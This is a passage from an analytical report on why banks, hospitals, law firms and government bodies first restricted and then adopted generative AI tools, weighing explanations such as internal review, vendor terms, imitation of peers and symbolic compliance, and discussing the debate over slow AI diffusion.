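| Defence | Military personnel and the country | The user, and the official who authorized the system | Only a system cleared for that kind of information |
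| US House | Constituents | The member | Approved cloud services, but not constituents' information |

NYU Langone and Allen & Overy gave staff a language model before most large banks did, even though a bad answer can kill a patient or lose a client's case. The severity of possible harm therefore does not explain which organisations adopted the technology first. Doctors and lawyers already check juniors' drafts and take personal responsibility for them, so their employers could treat a model's output as another draft. Morgan Stanley's early adoption fits this pattern, since its clients also receive the model's output only through a financial adviser.

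This reliance on professionals does not always prevent harm. Mass General Brigham's doctors kept much of what the model wrote, and LoDuca signed a filing full of cases that did not exist. A signature establishes who is to blame, but the patient or client may already have been harmed. Insurers and telephone companies usually have no equivalent sign-off for routine work, so they rely more on limiting what the tool may do.

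Rules on where data could be sent affected how organizations designed their tools more than whether they used them. Hospitals and insurers could send text to a supplier once they had the right contract, so they could adopt the tools within months. Defence organizations needed a cleared network or their own machines, and took longer to offer a tool that could handle restricted material.

The published cases are a biased sample, because journalists report bans by well-known employers and companies announce tools they are proud of. A hospital that never blocked ChatGPT, or a small law firm that blocked it and never bought a replacement, would probably go unreported. Phoenix Children's Hospital is a rare documented case of partial restriction. It told staff not to enter health records or personal information into ChatGPT but did not block the site, and its office staff used language models to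 draft letters to insurers, according to Darwin Research.

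## Competing explanations of the change from ban to adoption

The US House blocked Microsoft's Copilot and later bought it. Similarly, JPMorgan restricted ChatGPT and then gave its staff an assistant that ran on an OpenAI model. There are at least five possible explanations for such reversals. All could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about which firms moved first and how long they took.

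| Explanation | What should have happened if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| Internal review: firms refuse any new tool until they have checked it | A firm blocks an unapproved website but allows a model that has passed review, even at the same time |
| Vendor changes: suppliers began to offer acceptable terms | Adoption soon follows better terms and stops if the terms become unacceptable |
| Better models and competition: refusing became too costly | Adoption follows large improvements in models or launches by rivals |
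| Copying: firms did what their peers did | Firms act in clusters, and later ones choose what earlier ones chose |
| Display of diligence: controls mainly protect the firm from blame | Firms invest in policies and records but rarely measure whether these prevent harm |

### Theories of copying and accountability

The idea that firms copy one another has a long history in sociology. In *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields* (2000, first published in 1983), DiMaggio and Powell argue that organizations in the same field grow more alike as their managers try to change them. They describe three processes: coercive, in which organizations respond to pressure from the state or from others they depend on; mimetic, in which managers who are unsure what works imitate their peers; and normative, in which professionals with similar training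 bring the same ideas to different employers.

Only the mimetic process involves banks copying each other. Banks with the same supervisors, or with compliance officers who learned the same rules, could make identical decisions without knowing what their competitors were doing.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, studied why organizations were spending so much effort on risk management. *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004) distinguishes primary risk from secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. For a bank that allows chatbots, the primary risk is that a client's information leaks, and the secondary risk is that an examiner or a court blames the bank for it.

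Power argues that organizations increasingly manage the secondary risk, using detailed procedures and documents that an auditor can follow. One of his examples is the university reference. Each writer is sensible to be cautious, but as a result references now tell employers little. *Organized Uncertainty* (Power, 2008) links the growth of risk management more to accountability and legitimacy than to real dangers.

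Lauren Edelman's book *Working Law* (2016) explains how firms can shape the rules they are supposed to follow. American civil rights law banned discrimination in general terms, so employers had to decide what compliance meant. They set up measures such as grievance procedures, and judges came to accept these as signs of compliance, even when the measures did little to reduce discrimination.

*Let's Talk* (2019) applies Edelman's theory to financial regulation. It lists three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law. Banks' use of generative AI met all three. Supervisors' statements were general, nobody could count the leaks a control had prevented, and law firms and consultants told banks what the statements meant.

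### What the simultaneous bans show

The press reported restrictions at six large banks within three days in February 2023. Copying is one possible explanation for the timing, and others fit just as well. ChatGPT had become popular everywhere at once, and banks already used similar filters to block unapproved sites. If two banks bought their filter from the same supplier, and the supplier put ChatGPT in a blocked category, both would have lost access on the same day. Five of the six had also recently paid fines over unrecorded messages, so they could have acted at the same time because they wanted to look diligent.

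A researcher would need two kinds of evidence to separate these explanations: the date each bank changed its filter or policy, and internal messages showing whether staff had discussed other banks. No bank has published either. Copying is more plausible for banks that acted after the news broke, because a compliance officer who wanted to restrict ChatGPT could then cite JPMorgan as a precedent.

### Banks that built tools while others blocked them

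Differences between banks are more informative than the simultaneous bans. Morgan Stanley announced its GPT-4 service three weeks after the restrictions became public, although it had the same regulators as its competitors. Internal review explains that decision, and copying competitors does not, because the bank proposed a specific use with its own documents and controls.

Wells Fargo is an even better test because it treated two products differently in the same year. It limited employees' use of ChatGPT while running a customer assistant that soon relied on a Google language model. If the bank had feared language models in general, it probably would not have started by using one with customers.

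Banks outside the United States also varied in how open they were to generative AI. *Generative AI and LLMs in Industry* (2025), a review of company policies in 14 industries, reports that the Japanese bank Mizuho gave thousands of employees access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft. The review describes this approach as more open than that of Mizuho's peers. It describes the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco as more cautious, focusing on research and on following what regulators do.

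Internal review cannot fully explain these differences, because a review starts only when someone asks for one. Morgan Stanley's wealth management division had a large research library, advisers who needed to search it, and an executive who wanted the tool. A bank without such a sponsor could leave ChatGPT blocked indefinitely and still follow its own procedures. Individual managers' ambitions probably mattered a good deal, and none of the five explanations covers them well.

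The best evidence for the vendor explanation comes from cases in which the terms changed more than the model did. The House objected to where Copilot sent its data and later bought a version with better protections. In Hong Kong, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan withdrew Claude because of the supplier's terms, although the model worked as well as before. But JPMorgan acted about two months after Goldman Sachs, so it may also have copied Goldman's interpretation of the contract.

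### The months from restriction to rollout

The table shows the number of months from the first public report of a restriction to a large rollout. The true intervals may be longer, since some restrictions began before anyone reported them.

| Organization | Rollout | Months after the restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Space Force | The Air Force's experimental chatbot | 9 |
| Goldman Sachs | Coding assistant for thousands of developers | 16 |
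| JPMorgan | General assistant for about 50,000 employees | 17 |
| US House | Up to 6,000 Copilot licenses | 18 |
| Citigroup | Assistants for 140,000 employees | 22 |
| Goldman Sachs | General assistant for the whole firm | 28 |

Better vendor terms explain only part of these delays. ChatGPT Enterprise, for example, went on sale 11 months before JPMorgan's assistant reached 50,000 people.

Improvements in models do not explain the timing well either. GPT-4, a large advance on the model behind the original ChatGPT, came out three weeks after the restrictions. If model quality had been the main obstacle, banks should have adopted generative AI in 2023.

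Better models and competition may still have affected how hard executives pushed for adoption. A tool that writes usable reports is worth more effort to approve than one that gets the facts wrong, and a bank whose rivals have announced assistants has to explain to investors why it has none. The effects of these pressures are hard to measure because models improved throughout the period and more rivals launched tools every few months, so almost any rollout in 2024 would have followed both a better model and a competitor's announcement.

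The early adoption of coding assistants also fits both explanations. Models were good at programming, so better models could explain it. But programmers can test code before using it, and much code contains no client information, so a review committee would also have approved coding assistants early.

Goldman Sachs took almost two years to build its gateway. AXA built its assistant in three months but first gave it to only 1,000 people. Long delays like these would be expected if internal review explains the change from ban to adoption, but large companies are often slow to finish even software projects that raise no difficult questions of risk. No bank has published how many months its engineers spent building and how many they spent waiting for approval.

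### Whether the controls were for show

The WhatsApp cases are the best evidence that banks sometimes kept controls mainly for display. Bank of America could show an examiner its policy against unrecorded messages while its senior staff were breaking it. Power warned that people would come to worry about "being seen not to comply" and pay less attention to the underlying danger.

Some controls on chatbots have similar weaknesses. Employees can still use chatbots on their phones when office computers block them, and banks that require a person to review AI output have published little about how many errors the reviewers catch. Power also wrote that organizations "internally amplify imagined legal risks", which may describe compliance departments that banned chatbots before any regulator asked them to.

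Other controls were too expensive and too technical to be only for show. Goldman Sachs enforces its information barriers in the platform that supplies data to its models, although writing a policy would have been far cheaper. Blocks on AI tools also probably help explain why employees of financial firms put company data into them less often than technology workers do.

Power's distinction is also less clear for banks than for many other organizations. He accepts that the two kinds of risk may be the same for a company whose main asset is its reputation. Customers who stop trusting a bank can withdraw their money, and a fine is a real loss. A log that a bank keeps for its examiners can also help it trace a leak.

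Edelman's theory fits the later guidance better than it fits the bans of 2023. Singapore's supervisor based its 2024 good practices on what it saw at banks, and many large banks probably already had the inventories and named owners that the OCC's 2026 framework mentions. Banks' own choices may have helped define good practice for everyone else. But supervisors may have chosen these practices because they work, and regulators had already recommended inventories in their 2011 guidance on models. Data on whether banks with these controls have fewer incidents would help show whether the practices work.

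The limits on matters requiring attention (MRAs) that took effect in November 2026 offer a better test. If banks kept their AI controls mainly to satisfy examiners, some should now relax controls that do little to prevent legal violations or serious financial harm, but after only a month it is too early to tell whether they have.

### The argument over slow diffusion

The banks' delays bear on a wider dispute about how quickly AI spreads. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the broader process through which use spreads, and it may require changes to organizations, social norms and laws.

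Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay, quotes their description of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay to safety, because complex models are hard to test for every situation. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

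AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, replied that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked only at the most cautious ones. A doctor can consult a chatbot without asking anyone, even though a hospital may hold months of meetings before it buys a sepsis tool. The group cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argued that millions of people use such tools voluntarily, often against company policy.

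In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that these figures often give little information about how much people use AI or for what. They argued that most tasks are mundane even in risky professions, and cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

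Later British figures partly support both sides. A quarter of family doctors used generative AI in clinical work in 2025, up from a fifth in 2024, according to Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025). The survey found that 27% used it to suggest diagnoses. This must be a share of users, or about 7% of all family doctors, because 35% used it to write documentation, which is more than the share of doctors who used the technology at all. Meanwhile, 85% said their employer had not encouraged its use.

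The General Medical Council's *Understanding doctors’ experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK* similarly found that doctors who used generative AI had generally sought it out themselves, while employers often introduced the systems that support diagnosis and other decisions. The bold users in AI Futures Project's argument therefore exist, but they can act alone only with tools that require nothing from their employer.

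This limit matters even more in a bank, where an employee can ask a chatbot for advice on a phone but cannot connect it to the payment system without the bank's help. General assistants reached tens of thousands of bank employees within two years of the bans. But in 2026, only 2% of the firms that answered British regulators' questions about agents had given any agent broad autonomy, although models had become far more capable since 2023. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about costly errors.

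*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) raises a different objection, that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". This is fair in the banks' case, since JPMorgan's 17 months show how long the bank took to act and are poor evidence of what the models could do. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that they expected slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* restates their reasons: companies have to build products, change how people work and deal with regulation.

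### The advantage of large firms

A gateway costs a lot to build but relatively little to extend to another employee. If a gateway cost $20 million a year, a bank with 250,000 employees would pay $80 per employee, while a bank with 500 would pay $40,000. The small bank would buy something simpler, but it would still need people who can assess the supplier, negotiate the contract and test the results.

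*What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that small banks depend heavily on outside suppliers to keep up with AI. Executives at these banks want regulators to set standards that account for the added risk. Such standards could spare each bank from working out for itself what to demand of a supplier.

Revell (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *It's time for community banks to break free of 'core' limitations* that business licenses for AI could free small banks from the handful of companies that supply their core banking software. A license gives a bank with 500 employees access to much the same model that JPMorgan uses, but the bank still needs staff who can decide where the model is safe to use.

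Large banks also depend on outside developers. Kurshan and colleagues write that financial firms have moved toward subscribing to general-purpose models because models have become more expensive to develop and their risks are difficult to manage. A bank's size gives it more bargaining power and better software around the model, but it rarely gives the bank a leading model of its own.

Evidence on how size and compliance staff affect adoption is thin. *Small banks lead in AI, but scale lags* (Gibson, 2026) describes a study by the software company SAS and the research firm IDC, which found that small banks, credit unions and lenders were ahead in AI of similarly sized organizations in insurance, government, health care and life sciences. This counts against the idea that strict regulation alone keeps firms from using AI. Perhaps banks' experience with risk reviews helps them adopt it, or perhaps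 banking involves more work that AI can do. The study compared small firms with one another, so it cannot show how far small banks trail large ones. SAS also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI software to banks.

*Credit unions have an AI risk gap* (Adams, 2026) reports that banks are more likely than credit unions to rate AI model performance as a high risk. This may be because banks use AI for more consequential work, or because they employ more people to find problems. A larger risk department could make a firm both more worried about AI and better able to approve it.

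*The Innovation Tax* (2026) covers 809 US bank holding companies from 2018 to 2025. It counts a bank as an adopter if the bank's quarterly filings mention terms such as "generative AI" or "large language model". By this measure, adopters account for 4.8% of the observations. The study reports an "Implementation Tax", a cost of adopting the technology, and looks for a J-curve, in which performance falls before it recovers. Small banks would presumably find this cost harder to absorb.

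The study's measure of adoption is weak, however, because a bank could count as an adopter for warning investors about generative AI, while one that uses it without mentioning it would not count. The study also lists 66,894 observations for its adoption variable, although 809 banks over 32 quarters would give at most 25,888. It measures size by total assets, so it cannot separate the effect of a large compliance department from a large bank's other advantages.

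Size was not always an advantage. Bunq and Klarna put generative AI in front of customers before many larger banks had given it to all their staff. Smaller firms may need approval from fewer committees. Large firms' advantage is probably clearest in uses that need strict permissions and extensive testing, such as searching confidential documents.

### What the restrictions cost and what they prevented

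Bonabi and colleagues estimated that the Italian ban reduced programmers' output by 6.4%. At that rate, a programmer who went without a chatbot for 17 months would lose roughly one month of work. If the bank needed six of those months to build a safe system, the avoidable loss would be about 0.7 months. The loss may be quite different for employees who write memos or search documents.

Restrictions also led some employees to use generative AI without their employer's knowledge. A bank that allows a chatbot can record requests, train users and learn which tasks cause errors, but it can do none of this when an employee uses a personal phone. Untrained use can become common. In an Uppsala University survey of British family doctors, 95% of respondents had received no professional training in generative AI.

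The benefits of restrictions are harder to measure because they consist of events that did not happen. Cyberhaven's 2023 data imply roughly 370 attempts a day to paste confidential text into ChatGPT for every 100,000 employees, or 92,500 over 250 working days. Suppose a block stops all of them, and each leak that does serious harm costs $50 million. The expected saving depends on how often a paste leads to such a leak:

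expected saving = pastes stopped × chance of serious harm per paste × cost of that harm

The block saves about $4.6 million a year if the chance of a chatbot repeating one company's secrets to another is one in a million, and about $462 million if it is one in 10,000. There is no good estimate of this chance. The lack of any proven case suggests that it was low, but companies do not always discover or report leaks.

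A bank that leaks customer data may face costs even if no criminal or competitor sees the data, as Community Bank found. Community Bank would have avoided those costs if a block had prevented its leak, but it would never have known which incident the block had prevented.
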